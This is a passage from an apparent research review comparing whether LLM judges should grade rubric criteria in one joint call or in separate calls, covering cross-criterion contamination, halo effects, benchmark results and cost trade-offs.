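Contamination between criteria therefore doesn't have to come from training. In a joint call, the judge writes its verdicts one after another, and each depends on everything already in the context. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studied a related case, in which a judge grades several unrelated items in one prompt. Editing the text of a single generation showed that both the neighbouring items and the judge's own earlier verdicts influenced later verdicts. Taking a majority vote over nine shuffled orders still left 52% to 60% of the changed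 verdicts in place.

Human raters have a similar problem, known as the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay grading, with LLM judges and people scoring the same traits. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo score of 0.19, while the two human raters had scores of 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median judge scored 0.37 and the humans 0.53 and 0.59. A reward model trained on several ratings from the same annotator could therefore learn the halo effect from its labels under either design.

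*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdicts change when it sees all the criteria together rather than separately. The test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for each answer. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the four judges, the joint and separate verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of samples. Random variation can't explain this, because the judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation.

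Individual verdicts matched 88.7% of the time, so the 36% figure overstates the problem for any one criterion. At that rate, a list of nine criteria would match in full about 0.887⁹ = 34% of the time. The effect also depends on the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. The difference might therefore be smaller for a judge that scores only helpfulness and safety, but there would probably still be one.

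A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. The paper also compared the HealthBench verdicts with those of a stronger judge, GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate calls (%) | Agreement with GPT-4.1, joint call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 72.6 |

The two smaller judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls. Seeing related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context.

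The paper proposes SARA, a training method that still judges all criteria in a single call but brings the verdicts closer to those from separate calls. The judge writes a joint evaluation, then a slowly updated copy of the judge processes the analysis of each criterion with the other criteria removed. Training moves the judge's word probabilities closer to the copy's. On ResearchQA, the share of samples on which Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts fully matched rose from 22% to 59%.

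The paper says that these gains didn't reduce the quality of the judgements. That holds for three of the four judges, but Qwen3-8B's joint agreement with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. We would expect a drop for a judge whose separate verdicts were less accurate than its joint ones, because SARA trains the joint verdicts to imitate the separate ones.

### When separate calls are more accurate

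The largest measured advantage for separate calls comes from *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges could tell if a response met each requirement of an instruction. The table gives balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet requirements.

| Judge | Reasoning before the verdict | Joint call (%) | Separate calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
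| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 69.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 70.4 | 82.2 |

However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably favours separate calls. Four judges first assessed each full checklist in one call, and Pan and colleagues discarded every requirement on which all four agreed. The benchmark therefore contains the cases where joint judging was least reliable. The judges then assessed those cases one requirement at a time, and whenever all four agreed, Pan and colleagues treated their verdict as the correct answer. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the final labels in a sample of 160.

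Other experiments suggest that the difference depends on the judge and the task. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that joint calls lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. They made a 3-billion-parameter judge more likely to mark a criterion as met, but affected a 20-billion-parameter judge much less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on long records of AI agents at work. Every judge scored lower with four or five criteria per call than with one, often by 10 points or more. On research reports, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

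One benchmark provides evidence against separate calls. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and tested 12 judges on the same pairs. When the judges had to explain their verdicts, separate calls lowered agreement with people by 3.0 points. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to wins for the first response, wins for the second, and ties.

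PRIMEAPE is a poor test of conflicts between helpfulness and safety, though. People judged the two responses equally safe in 94.6% of cases. They preferred one response on one criterion and the other on another in only 10.2% of pairs.

### What separate calls cost

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give the fullest comparison of costs. They ran three inexpensive judges on nine sets of responses with human labels. The 5,003 verdicts took 5,003 requests with separate calls and 1,021 with joint calls. They also repeated the joint calls for about a tenth of the responses to see how many verdicts change even when the method stays the same.

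| Judge | Joint calls | Separate calls | Cost ratio | Verdicts that differed between modes (%) | Verdicts that changed on repeating joint calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.82 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.79 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.23 | 22.6 | 12.1 |

Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much. Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, and the judge explains every criterion in either mode. For two of the judges, the provider also charged less for instructions it had already processed. DeepSeek's cost ratio is low partly because different providers handled its two runs at different prices. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

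More than half of the verdict changes might have happened without any change of mode. Accuracy changed little overall. Of the 27 comparisons between modes, one for each judge on each dataset, 16 showed accuracy within a 5-point margin, seven were inconclusive and four showed a clear difference. Joint calls were more accurate in two of those four, by about 6 points each on student essays. Separate calls were more accurate in the other two, by 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and 4.5 points on HelpSteer2.

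A developer could make separate calls even cheaper by putting the response before the criterion. The provider could then process the response once and reuse the result, just as a conditioned reward model can when its instruction comes last. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion first, so the judge had to process the response again for every criterion. For unrelated items, Xie and Alanwar similarly recommend grading the ambiguous ones in separate prompts and recovering most of the extra cost by reusing the text the prompts share.
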